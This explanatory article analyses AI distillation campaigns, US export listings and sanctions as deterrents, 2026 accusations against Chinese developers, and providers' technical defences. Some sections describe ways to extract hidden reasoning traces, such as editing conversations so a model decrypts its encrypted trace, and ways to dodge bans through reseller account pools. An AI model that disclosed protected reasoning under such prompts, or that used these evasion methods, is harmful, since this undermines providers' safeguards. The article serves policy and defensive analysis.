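# Entity listing and sanctions as deterrents against AI model distillation campaigns

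## What a distillation campaign is and what a trade listing can do to a firm

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models, mostly to turn a large, expensive model into a small, cheap one. Since early 2026, distillation has also been the subject of a trade dispute. American laboratories and US agencies accuse Chinese AI developers of running distillation campaigns, in which they covertly collect the outputs of American models in bulk, without permission, to train competing models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the most detailed accusation, alleges that three Chinese firms made over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

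American policy analysts have proposed two main penalties. The Commerce Department could put the firms on its Entity List, which restricts what a foreign company can obtain from US suppliers, or the Treasury could impose blocking sanctions, which cut a company off from American money and business. Whether either penalty would make a firm stop depends on what the firm gains from distilling, what it still has to lose, and whether stopping would spare it the penalty.

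### How one model trains another

The developer sends a large set of prompts, such as maths problems, coding tasks and questions about documents, to the stronger model (the teacher) and stores the responses. It then trains a weaker model (the student) on the pairs of prompt and response. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training objective. Training adjusts the student's parameters to raise the probability it gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the teacher's response, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. Over many thousands of responses, the student comes to write more like the teacher.

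None of this requires the teacher's own parameters, which laboratories guard closely. An account that can send prompts and receive text is enough.

The simplest way to use a teacher is to copy its responses. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes developers also using a stronger model to invent practice tasks, filter errors out of training data, and grade the student's work. Grading matters because of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the student attempts a problem and receives a reward if it succeeds. A sum is easy to check, but checking whether a program still has all its features after being converted to another programming language takes a capable grader. A distiller can prompt the teacher to do this grading, and the grades then shape what the student learns even though it never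 sees the teacher's solutions.

### Why the working is worth more than the answer

Recent models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the standard pipeline, in which the teacher supplies prompts, traces and answers together as training data. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, but the trace can run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the student can imitate each of them.

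In a side experiment for a study of defences, Ma and colleagues trained small student models on either the full traces of a 7-billion-parameter teacher or its final answers alone. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.9% with the traces and 6.1% without them on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. On MATH, a harder set, it scored 44.2% and 10.4%. The smallest student, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, gained little from the traces on MATH, scoring 8.2% with them and 6.5% without. These are small models doing maths, very different from the systems in dispute, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

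The student seems to learn, in part, a way of working from the teacher's traces. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compared students trained on traces that ended in right answers with students trained on traces that ended in wrong ones. Both groups' internal representations had moved away from the original model's in a way consistent with a shared reasoning pattern. If that holds more widely, a distiller can get some use even from traces that end in wrong answers.

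But a trace only helps a student that can learn from it. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several linked facts. Training on answers alone raised its score on MuSiQue from 34.2% to 56.2% but lowered its score on a related benchmark, which it had not trained on, from 51.6% to 47.9%. Training on the student's own unedited traces gave 42.6% on MuSiQue and 52.1% on the related benchmark. The best results, 58.4% and 68.6%, came from traces that a teacher model had revised and the researchers had then selected for how well the student could use them. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) tested 55 pairings of eleven teachers with five students on the same 5,000 maths problems, and the students' results varied greatly with the pairing. So the value of a stolen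 dataset depends on who uses it and which model they train.

Because reasoning traces are valuable, many developers of proprietary models withhold them or show only a high-level summary, according to *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025). A distiller then has to prompt the model to reveal its reasoning. Anthropic reports prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it down step by step. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, also lists two indirect methods: giving the model a draft chain of reasoning to criticise and improve, and asking it to explain in full how it grades an answer.

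### Where permission ends

Nothing in the training procedure separates a distillation campaign from ordinary distillation. Permission does. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it takes place inside one company or under a permissive licence for an open model. CNAS gives examples: Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions with published weights, and OpenAI has sold customers tools for distilling its models. A campaign, by contrast, breaks the provider's terms of use, and it involves concealment, scale and a rival model at the end. (Anthropic calls these campaigns "distillation attacks" and CNAS and the Forum speak of "adversarial distillation". The definitions differ at the edges. CNAS, for instance, confines the term to work for a foreign adversary or for entities under its jurisdiction.)

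The difference is hard to see from the provider's side. Anthropic gives an example of the kind of prompt it received, with instructions for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete and transparent reasoning. Any business customer might write that. According to Anthropic, the sign of a campaign is that variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. The Forum stresses that every method on its list also has harmless uses. This matters for penalties as well as defences, since a government must identify distillers before it can punish them.

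### What a firm loses when BIS lists it

The Entity List is run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. BIS began it in 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and the grounds for listing have since widened considerably. BIS's regulations now require "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This standard is well below the proof needed for a criminal conviction. The conduct also doesn't have to involve American goods, since under the rule that created the test, the activities "need not involve items or activities" under US export rules (Federal Register, 2008). Copying a model's outputs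 could therefore, in principle, justify a listing even if no controlled item was ever exported.

The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body chaired by Commerce, makes the decision. State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury also have seats. Under BIS's rules, the committee can add a firm by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one. A listed firm can petition for removal, but it stays under the restrictions while the committee considers the request. The wait can be long, and a lawyer for one Singaporean company told The Wire China that his client was "in limbo".

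Once a firm is on the list, anyone supplying it with items subject to the Export Administration Regulations needs a licence. Those items include American chips, manufacturing equipment, software and technical know-how, and, for some listed firms, certain products that foreign factories make with American technology. The scope varies from entry to entry. The most common policy on licence applications is a presumption of denial, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025). BIS's regulations also allow almost none of the usual licence exceptions. For an AI developer, the obvious loss is computing hardware.

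According to the FAQs, a listing does not by itself forbid Americans to buy from the firm or to deal with it in other ways that involve no controlled item. Banks can still make wire transfers that don't finance an illegal export. The restrictions also do not automatically cover the firm's subsidiaries and sister companies. A 2025 BIS rule, the Affiliates Rule, would have extended them to firms at least half owned by a listed one, but the government suspended it soon after issuing it.

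For a company whose product is a language model, these gaps cover much of the business. It can keep selling access to customers abroad, including American ones. If it publishes its models' weights (the trained parameters), anyone can keep downloading and running them after a listing. CNAS notes that the large American cloud companies host open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three firms in Anthropic's report. A listing also does not cover rented computing, because BIS does not currently treat cloud services, or answers that a model sends over the internet, as controlled items. A listing for distillation therefore might not make it illegal for an American laboratory to keep answering the listed firm's prompts, though the laboratory's own terms would still forbid the access.

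### How far blocking sanctions go

Blocking sanctions are broader than an Entity listing, which restricts specified supplies and leaves other dealings lawful. A blocking order freezes whatever the firm has under US jurisdiction and forbids US persons to deal with it at all unless the Treasury allows an exception. American banks cannot process its payments, investors cannot buy its shares, customers cannot pay for its models, and cloud companies cannot rent it servers. The order also covers subsidiaries, under what CNAS calls the Treasury's 50 percent rule. Foreign banks and business partners are not US persons, but many of them need access to dollars and American banks, so they tend to avoid blocked firms. CNAS counts on this effect, which it calls a "compliance cascade".

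CNAS proposes a services ban as a middle option between the Entity List and full blocking sanctions. It would bar American cloud and AI companies from serving a named developer but leave the developer's bank accounts and investors untouched. CNAS would apply the ban to Chinese developers first and reserve blocking sanctions for those that continued their distillation campaigns. The ban would close the Entity List's gap on rented computing, but only for American providers.

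A firm's potential losses under each measure depend on its business. Even a blocking order would do less harm to a developer that sells mainly inside China, runs on Chinese chips and has Chinese shareholders than to one that has foreign customers and plans to raise money abroad.

### When a penalty changes the decision

*AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another American think tank, argues that the accused companies presumably knew they were breaking the terms of service and went ahead "because the expected cost is trivial relative to the value". On this view, only meaningful penalties would change that calculation.

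Let B be the value to the firm of the data it would collect and c the cost of collecting it: accounts, resellers, replacements for accounts that the provider closes. Let L be what the firm would lose if the penalty came. The firm puts the chance of the penalty at p1 if it distils and at p0 if it doesn't. Distilling is then worth B − c − p1 × L, and refraining is worth −p0 × L. The firm does better to refrain only if

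(p1 − p0) × L > B − c.

The left side is the extra penalty the firm can expect because it distils, and the right side is its net gain from the data. The figures below are invented, and their units are arbitrary.

| Situation | B | c | Net gain (B − c) | L | p1 − p0 | Extra expected penalty | Does the firm stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A heavy penalty that depends on conduct | 60 | 10 | 50 | 400 | 0.2 | 80 | Yes |
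| Other rules have already taken three quarters of what it could lose | 60 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | No |
| The firm expects a listing whatever it does | 60 | 10 | 50 | 400 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Defences cut the yield by 90%, and there is no penalty | 6 | 10 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

When L is 400, a difference of just over 0.125 between p1 and p0 is enough to deter the firm. When L is 100, the difference has to exceed 0.5, so the government would have to usually catch distillers and usually act against them. The size of L matters for Chinese AI developers because the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China as a whole, and a listing cannot take away chips that a firm was already barred from buying. The firm would lose whatever American supplies it could still buy, and some people would avoid dealing with it because it was listed.

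Arguments for listing seem to neglect the third row most. A severe penalty gives a firm no reason to stop distilling if it expects the same penalty anyway, and the breadth of the Entity List standard makes that expectation plausible. In its case for action, IAPS cites evidence that the Chinese military has sought DeepSeek's models, which could support a listing even if DeepSeek had never distilled a US model. The more grounds Washington has for listing a firm, the less it matters to the firm whether distillation is one of them. It would help if the State Department told the named developers directly which conduct would trigger a penalty and what would make the penalty worse, as CNAS proposes. Such a warning raises p1 and, if the firms believe that good behaviour will be rewarded, lowers p0.

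Deterrence is also difficult after a listing, because the firm has already suffered the loss. Only the threat of something worse or the hope of getting off the list can then influence its next decision, and there is little hope of removal when a committee must agree to it unanimously. This is an argument for holding some penalties in reserve, as CNAS suggests with its blocking sanctions, though doing so also means that the first penalty is mild.

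Defences lower the distiller's net gain, which is the other side of the inequality. They reduce B when they spoil the data, and they raise c when they force a distiller to buy more accounts. Even imperfect defences are useful because they reduce the penalty needed to deter a campaign. In the second row, a penalty of 20 was too small to offset a net gain of 50. If defences cut the yield by 60%, B falls to 24 and the net gain to 14, so the same penalty is enough.

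Nobody outside the firms can say with much confidence how large B is. CNAS reasons from the firms' behaviour that, in so competitive a market, distilling without a benefit would be "a remarkable strategic error". It concedes that measuring the gains directly would mean training a Chinese developer's model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. IAPS, which also favours penalties, is more doubtful about the gains. It notes that a teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with what a student has already learned, and that distillation may not help reinforcement learning. CNAS's account of borrowed graders is a reasonable reply on reinforcement learning, but the laboratory results above show that the gains depend heavily on the student.

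The inequality also treats the firm as a single, well-informed decision-maker. Companies may misjudge the odds, or care more about this year's model than about a sanction that could come in two years. The person who makes the decision may also not bear the loss. Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to individual researchers, and a researcher under pressure to ship a model could give little weight to a loss that would fall on shareholders. Perhaps for this reason, IAPS suggests that sanctions should cover the firms' principals as well as the firms.

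### Stopping a firm, weakening it, and warning others about it

A penalty that fails to deter a firm may still incapacitate it, meaning that it reduces the firm's ability to distil. Anthropic argues this about export controls in general, on the grounds that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so restricting chips also limits the campaigns. Anthropic is an interested party, since it is the accuser and has long supported chip controls. CNAS observes that distillation lets a developer use fewer of its own chips, because the teacher model produces the data on American hardware. The two claims are compatible because they apply to different stages. Collecting the data takes accounts and money but hardly any chips, so a listing barely affects it. Training a student model on the data and running it for millions of users takes a lot of chips. A listing can slow those later stages to the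 extent that the firm still depends on American supplies and cannot find substitutes or rent machines elsewhere.

Technical defences incapacitate a firm more directly than a trade listing does, because they act on the data itself. A firm that receives useless traces cannot distil from them, even if the threat of sanctions does not deter it.

A listing can also discourage third parties from dealing with the firm. BIS advises American companies to treat any transaction with a listed party as a "red flag", even if the transaction remains legal. IAPS expects cloud providers, chip distributors and equipment vendors to infer that such business carries regulatory risk, and investors may infer the same. If they pull back, the firm loses more than the regulations take from it, so L is larger than the rules alone would suggest. This extra loss can deter the firm only if the firm anticipates it when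 deciding whether to run a distillation campaign; otherwise it only adds to the punishment.

A firm's troubles after a listing are poor evidence of deterrence, because a listing can also harm a firm by limiting what it can do or by warning others away from it. A deterred firm stops distilling while it could still continue. If the listing has instead incapacitated the firm, it keeps trying but achieves less. If the listing has worked as a signal, banks, cloud companies or investors should be turning down business that the law still allows.

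## The campaigns US laboratories and agencies reported in 2026

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation campaigns in February 2026. In September it accused all three again, together with four more Chinese developers, and reported much larger volumes. The US government had not penalised any of them for distillation in between, so these months can't show how a firm responds to a listing. They do show what evidence a government would have for listing one, most of which comes from the American companies that say the developers copied them.

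### The disclosures, from February to September

OpenAI was the first to complain, saying in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts suspected of distilling OpenAI's models. This was soon after DeepSeek's app topped the iPhone charts, and DeepSeek was among the companies OpenAI had investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

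In February 2026, three laboratories published accounts of distillation. According to CNAS, OpenAI described a "maturing ecosystem" in which distillers changed their methods as OpenAI added protections. Google reported a single campaign of about 100,000 queries to Gemini but did not say who was behind it, according to Lawfare. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax mostly targeted coding and tool use. DeepSeek's prompts covered reasoning and grading. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to rewrite politically sensitive questions in a form that would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

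The White House took up the complaint in a 23 April memo from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, which Axios covered in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a 10 June letter to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory, according to Business Today's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities*.

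In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total at over 151 million in a threat report that also covered Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (called Z.ai abroad), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic gave no counts for SenseTime or MiniMax. The daily averages in this table are totals divided by the number of days, assuming that "May to July" means all three months.

| Anthropic's disclosure | Developer | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
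|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | not stated | over 13 million | – |
| February | Moonshot | not stated | over 3.4 million | – |
| February | DeepSeek | not stated | over 150,000 | – |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
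| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two Alibaba figures both cover 1 May to 5 June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Comparing developers' totals is also misleading because the periods differ in length. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The number of exchanges also differs from the number of training examples, because some prompts asked Claude to grade or tidy data that the developer already had, and others came from the developers' own customers.

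In September, the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA also issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Anthropic's list of companies overlaps with theirs but leaves out StepFun and includes Xiaomi and SenseTime.

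### How the prompts reach an American model

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. A Chinese developer that wants it in bulk usually goes through a transfer station, a reseller that gives users in blocked countries access to US models through pools of accounts, many of them fraudulent. The station forwards the developer's prompts under its own accounts and sends back the answers. It often does this from a rented server in Hong Kong or Singapore, so the requests appear to the US company to come from a customer there.

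Running a station takes little engineering. CNAS describes two free Chinese programs, One-API and New-API, that manage the credentials, spread requests over the accounts and bill the customers. Resellers advertise on ordinary shopping sites such as Taobao, where the largest seller of Claude access had made over 50,000 transactions. Getting accounts is harder. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) draws on research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found suppliers registering accounts in bulk, selling foreign phone numbers for verification and forging identity documents. Where a provider demands a live check, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to pass it. Anthropic says some stations also use stolen credit cards and stolen API keys (the codes that let a company's software call a model).

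Despite all this, Chinese users pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price, Uren reports. Stations collect free sign-up credits, split one subscription among several users, and sometimes charge for a leading model while secretly supplying a cheaper one. They can also sell their customers' conversations. Most of those customers have nothing to do with distillation. They include students, professors and programmers who want to use Claude, and their money keeps the network running whether or not any laboratory is buying. CNAS found that one large station, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses. The distiller's cost, c in the inequality above, is therefore low, and a ban raises it only a little.

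Anthropic says Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, disguised with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections. After Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second pool.

A developer can also buy saved conversations instead of using accounts to collect them. Transfer stations and other intermediaries save users' prompts and Claude's answers, usually without telling the users, and sell the logs. According to Anthropic, SenseTime trained on transcripts from such vendors. MiniMax allegedly resold access itself through a shell company, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect the conversations. That is plausible, although reselling access to Claude can also make money.

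In the September report, Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded some customer requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and it kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to selected customers who were using its models inside coding tools such as Claude Code. Anthropic says Xiaomi let its own model answer, then replayed the saved sessions through Claude to produce better training data, and suspects that Xiaomi offered one of its models for free partly to attract sessions worth replaying.

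Forwarding gives a distiller, at no cost, the realistic, messy tasks of real customers, which invented prompts don't provide. It also exposes those customers. The forwarded material included names, company data and, in one case, live credentials for a Russian government database.

### Who measured this, and what others can check

A listing names a company, so the evidence has to connect the prompts to that company and not just to a proxy it rented. In February Anthropic said it had matched IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that industry partners had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms. Metadata in the Moonshot traffic matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of the MiniMax campaign fitted the company's published product plans.

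These are sensible indicators, and a match with a named employee is fairly strong evidence. But Anthropic has described its evidence without publishing it, so outsiders cannot tell how many of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges carried metadata pointing to the company and how many Anthropic assigned to it because they came through the same network. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details, since distillers would learn from them what to hide.

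Shared networks are the weakest point in attributing requests to particular firms. Some of the accounts that Anthropic traced to Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and the stations mix distillation traffic with other users' traffic. Counting by account could therefore attribute one firm's prompts to another. The count could also be too low, because CNAS points out that customers can reach Claude through Amazon's cloud, and Amazon promises not to share their prompts with Anthropic. Anthropic reports high confidence in its September attributions but gives no margin of error for the counts.

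It is also not always clear who acted. Anthropic attributed the Alibaba campaign to "operators affiliated with Alibaba", which could mean a team under orders from management or contractors whom management hardly knew about. The distinction matters for deterrence because a threat can only work on someone who is able to stop the campaign.

The forwarding allegations are more specific than the counts. One user, whom Anthropic thinks the Chinese military probably employed or directed, believed he was using Kimi when he uploaded surveillance records from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. If he sent that request to Kimi and it reached Claude, someone forwarded it. A reseller between him and Moonshot could have done so, but resellers that swap models normally substitute a cheaper one. Moonshot's logs would settle whether the company forwarded the request, and any answers its customers kept might too.

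Anthropic also has a stake in the outcome because it competes with these developers. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reported that Anthropic's June letter asked Congress to close loopholes in chip controls and to "penalize PRC labs responsible for distillation attacks". The letter reached the senators a day before a committee hearing on AI. Music publishers are meanwhile suing Anthropic for allegedly copying lyrics to train Claude, which it defends as fair use. American developers have distilled each other's models too. Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs in training. These facts don't make Anthropic's numbers wrong, but they let the accused firms argue that any penalty is selective.

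Alibaba had no comment on the June letter, Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. An American official told Reuters that US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, and that the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique. According to the official, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Khaleej Times published the Reuters investigation as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

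Better evidence may be possible. In *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, suggested looking for traces of the teacher model's language in the student's and measuring how similar the two models are. This test would not depend on the accuser's logs, but it would have trouble ruling out innocent sources of similarity, because the public internet now contains a lot of text written by Claude and GPT models.

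### The dates in the September advisory

The joint advisory ought to help, because it comes from agencies that do not sell models and covers several American providers. But when the agencies say who did what, they list companies, models and skills without describing the evidence, and some of the details can't be right.

According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, DeepSeek distilled twelve named models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) records that DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Most of the models on the list came out after R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, the Gemini 2.5 previews that spring, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were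 certainly available in time. Two other entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", match no OpenAI product name exactly.

Later versions explain part of this, because DeepSeek kept updating R1 and V3 under the same names. It released R1-0528 on 28 May 2025 and V3.2 on 1 December 2025, according to the encyclopaedia article *DeepSeek (chatbot)*. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, tested R1-0528. That version could have learned from Claude 3.7 or the Gemini previews, and V3.2 from every model on the list. If the agencies meant the whole R1 and V3 families, the list is possible.

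The period still doesn't fit the list of models, because nobody could have distilled GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, whichever DeepSeek model they were training. Either the campaign lasted longer than the agencies state or some models don't belong on the list. The agencies also describe R1 as "released in early 2025", which suggests they meant the original R1.

The mistake affects one of the agencies' main arguments, that the $5.6 million training cost DeepSeek reported for V3 is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3 of December 2024, so most of the agencies' list, including anything DeepSeek later took from Claude or GPT-5, is irrelevant to it. The agencies may still be right about the cost, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available and OpenAI was investigating DeepSeek at about that time.

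The entries for other companies have similar problems. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model. M2 came out in October 2025, a few weeks before Gemini 3 Pro, so this claim too can be true only of a later version. The list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so no one needs permission to train on its outputs.

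None of this clears DeepSeek. The errors look like the result of merging several companies' reports without checking the dates. They still matter for a penalty, because BIS needs "specific and articulable facts", and the claims containing the errors are among the most specific the government has made public. The committee that decides on listings can use nonpublic evidence, but a firm that wants to contest its listing, or persuade other governments to ignore it, would start by challenging the dates.

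### How much the student owes to the teacher

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Khaleej Times reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kratsios acknowledged in the April memo that the resulting models do not replicate the full capabilities of the American ones, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

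CNAS cites Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who estimated that the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for R1's supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate good solutions. CNAS concludes that even a share of the February tokens would exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude".

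That comparison overstates the amount for DeepSeek, which made less than 1% of the exchanges. At Lambert's rate, that is between one and four billion tokens, fewer than R1's set contained, whereas an equal three-way split would have given each firm about 8 to 21 times R1's set. The comparison does hold for MiniMax, with over 100 billion tokens, and it would hold for DeepSeek by July, when two weeks of traffic came to a similar amount. But a developer will discard some of this data, and much of DeepSeek's July traffic may have been customers' requests that it never trained on.

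The Reuters investigation examined the Chinese side through more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It leaves little doubt that Chinese researchers and companies widely train on the outputs of American models. In a November 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 examples for further training of a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Government policy documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though they don't tell companies to distil American models.

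These documents can't show how much a leading Chinese model would lose without American data. The published projects are small and mostly concern narrow skills, and researchers described them openly. They differ greatly from the 151 million exchanges made through fake accounts. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

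Benchmark results are also inconclusive. Chinese models tend to come closer to American ones on software engineering than on abstract puzzles, as one would expect if they had distilled coding skills. CNAS concedes that the same pattern would appear if the developers had put their limited computing power into useful skills. Anthropic reports that its own experiments produced a significant improvement with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

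On this evidence, distillation probably saves a developer time and money on particular skills, but no one has shown that it is the main reason for China's progress. Qian, quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, says that such beliefs shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

The forwarding allegations bear on B in a way that the training estimates don't cover. If DeepSeek and Moonshot did give customers Claude's answers under their own names, they had a better product that same day, before any training. A firm doing this would lose more than training data if it stopped, and it doesn't think distillation has closed the gap between its own models and Claude.

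### After the naming in February

Anthropic's published totals rose from 16 million exchanges in February to 151 million for Alibaba alone in September. Some of this increase may reflect better detection rather than defiance. Anthropic strengthened its classifiers when it launched its Fable 5 model, and it now tries to attribute a whole network to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time.

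The two Alibaba counts show how difficult the comparison is. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million of the later 151 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks after 5 June, at over two million a day. That would be more than three times the earlier rate and would mean that Alibaba sped up around the time Anthropic accused it. But the later count may include older traffic that Anthropic missed in June and later attributed to Alibaba, and the published figures are consistent with either explanation.

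DeepSeek's increase is harder to attribute to an undercount in February. Anthropic would have had to miss nearly 99% of DeepSeek's traffic in that count for the true volume to have matched the 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July. Some of the increase presumably comes from forwarding customers' requests, which is a change in DeepSeek's activity but hardly a sign of restraint. Firms that Anthropic hadn't named don't seem to have heeded the warning either. Xiaomi's alleged campaign ran in March and April, just after the first disclosure. Alibaba's began one day before the White House memo and continued for six weeks after it, according to the dates in the June letter.

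So if Anthropic's attributions are right, publicity did not stop the campaigns. But it did the firms very little harm, so L in the inequality was close to zero. The April memo promised only to explore ways of holding them accountable, and Uren mocked it for "committing to exploring measures, but not actually taking them". The firms ignored an accusation that carried no penalty, which is only weak evidence that they would ignore a listing.

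There is one small sign that some Chinese developers had begun to worry by the autumn. Khaleej Times, citing one person familiar with the discussions, reports that developers have asked the industry ministry in Beijing where the line falls between ordinary use of foreign models and organised collection.

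## Technical defences and how long they hold

While Washington debated penalties, American laboratories limited what distillers could get out of their models. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* cited early evidence that distillers were harvesting 90% to 99% less data from Claude. A cut that large could achieve much of what penalties are meant to achieve, but it may not last, because distillers found ways around the earlier defences.

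### Hiding the reasoning

Providers first defended against distillation by returning less information in each reply. They used to include token probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each possible next token was, which teach a student model more than the chosen token alone. Many providers have since restricted them, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also show summaries instead of full reasoning traces, which gives a distiller less to copy but makes it harder for an honest programmer to see where the model's reasoning went wrong.

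But the full trace still exists, and distillers have tried to make the model repeat or reconstruct it. Anthropic saw Moonshot turn to this in a later phase of the campaign it disclosed in February.

Encrypting Claude's reasoning traces may not be enough to protect them. Claude needs its earlier reasoning when a task runs over many turns, and the customer's software has to send the whole conversation back with each request. Anthropic therefore gives the customer the trace in an encrypted form that Claude can read but the customer cannot. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, a user could edit the conversation before a trace to get Claude to decrypt and print it. Anthropic calls such editing a common and publicly documented technique in distillation campaigns.

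Anthropic calls the check that blocks it preserved thinking. When a customer's software sends a trace back, the API (the interface through which that software calls Claude) verifies that the trace arrives with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error. A developer can choose to have the trace removed instead, in which case Claude answers without seeing it and Anthropic also removes every later trace in the conversation. The check tests only for a match and doesn't judge the customer's intent, so better wording won't get a distiller past it.

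Anthropic introduced the check gradually. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only API accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse in new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers every account. The rules also apply to customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The exemption let distillers avoid the check on the first four models by using older accounts, which presumably made those accounts more valuable to account resellers.

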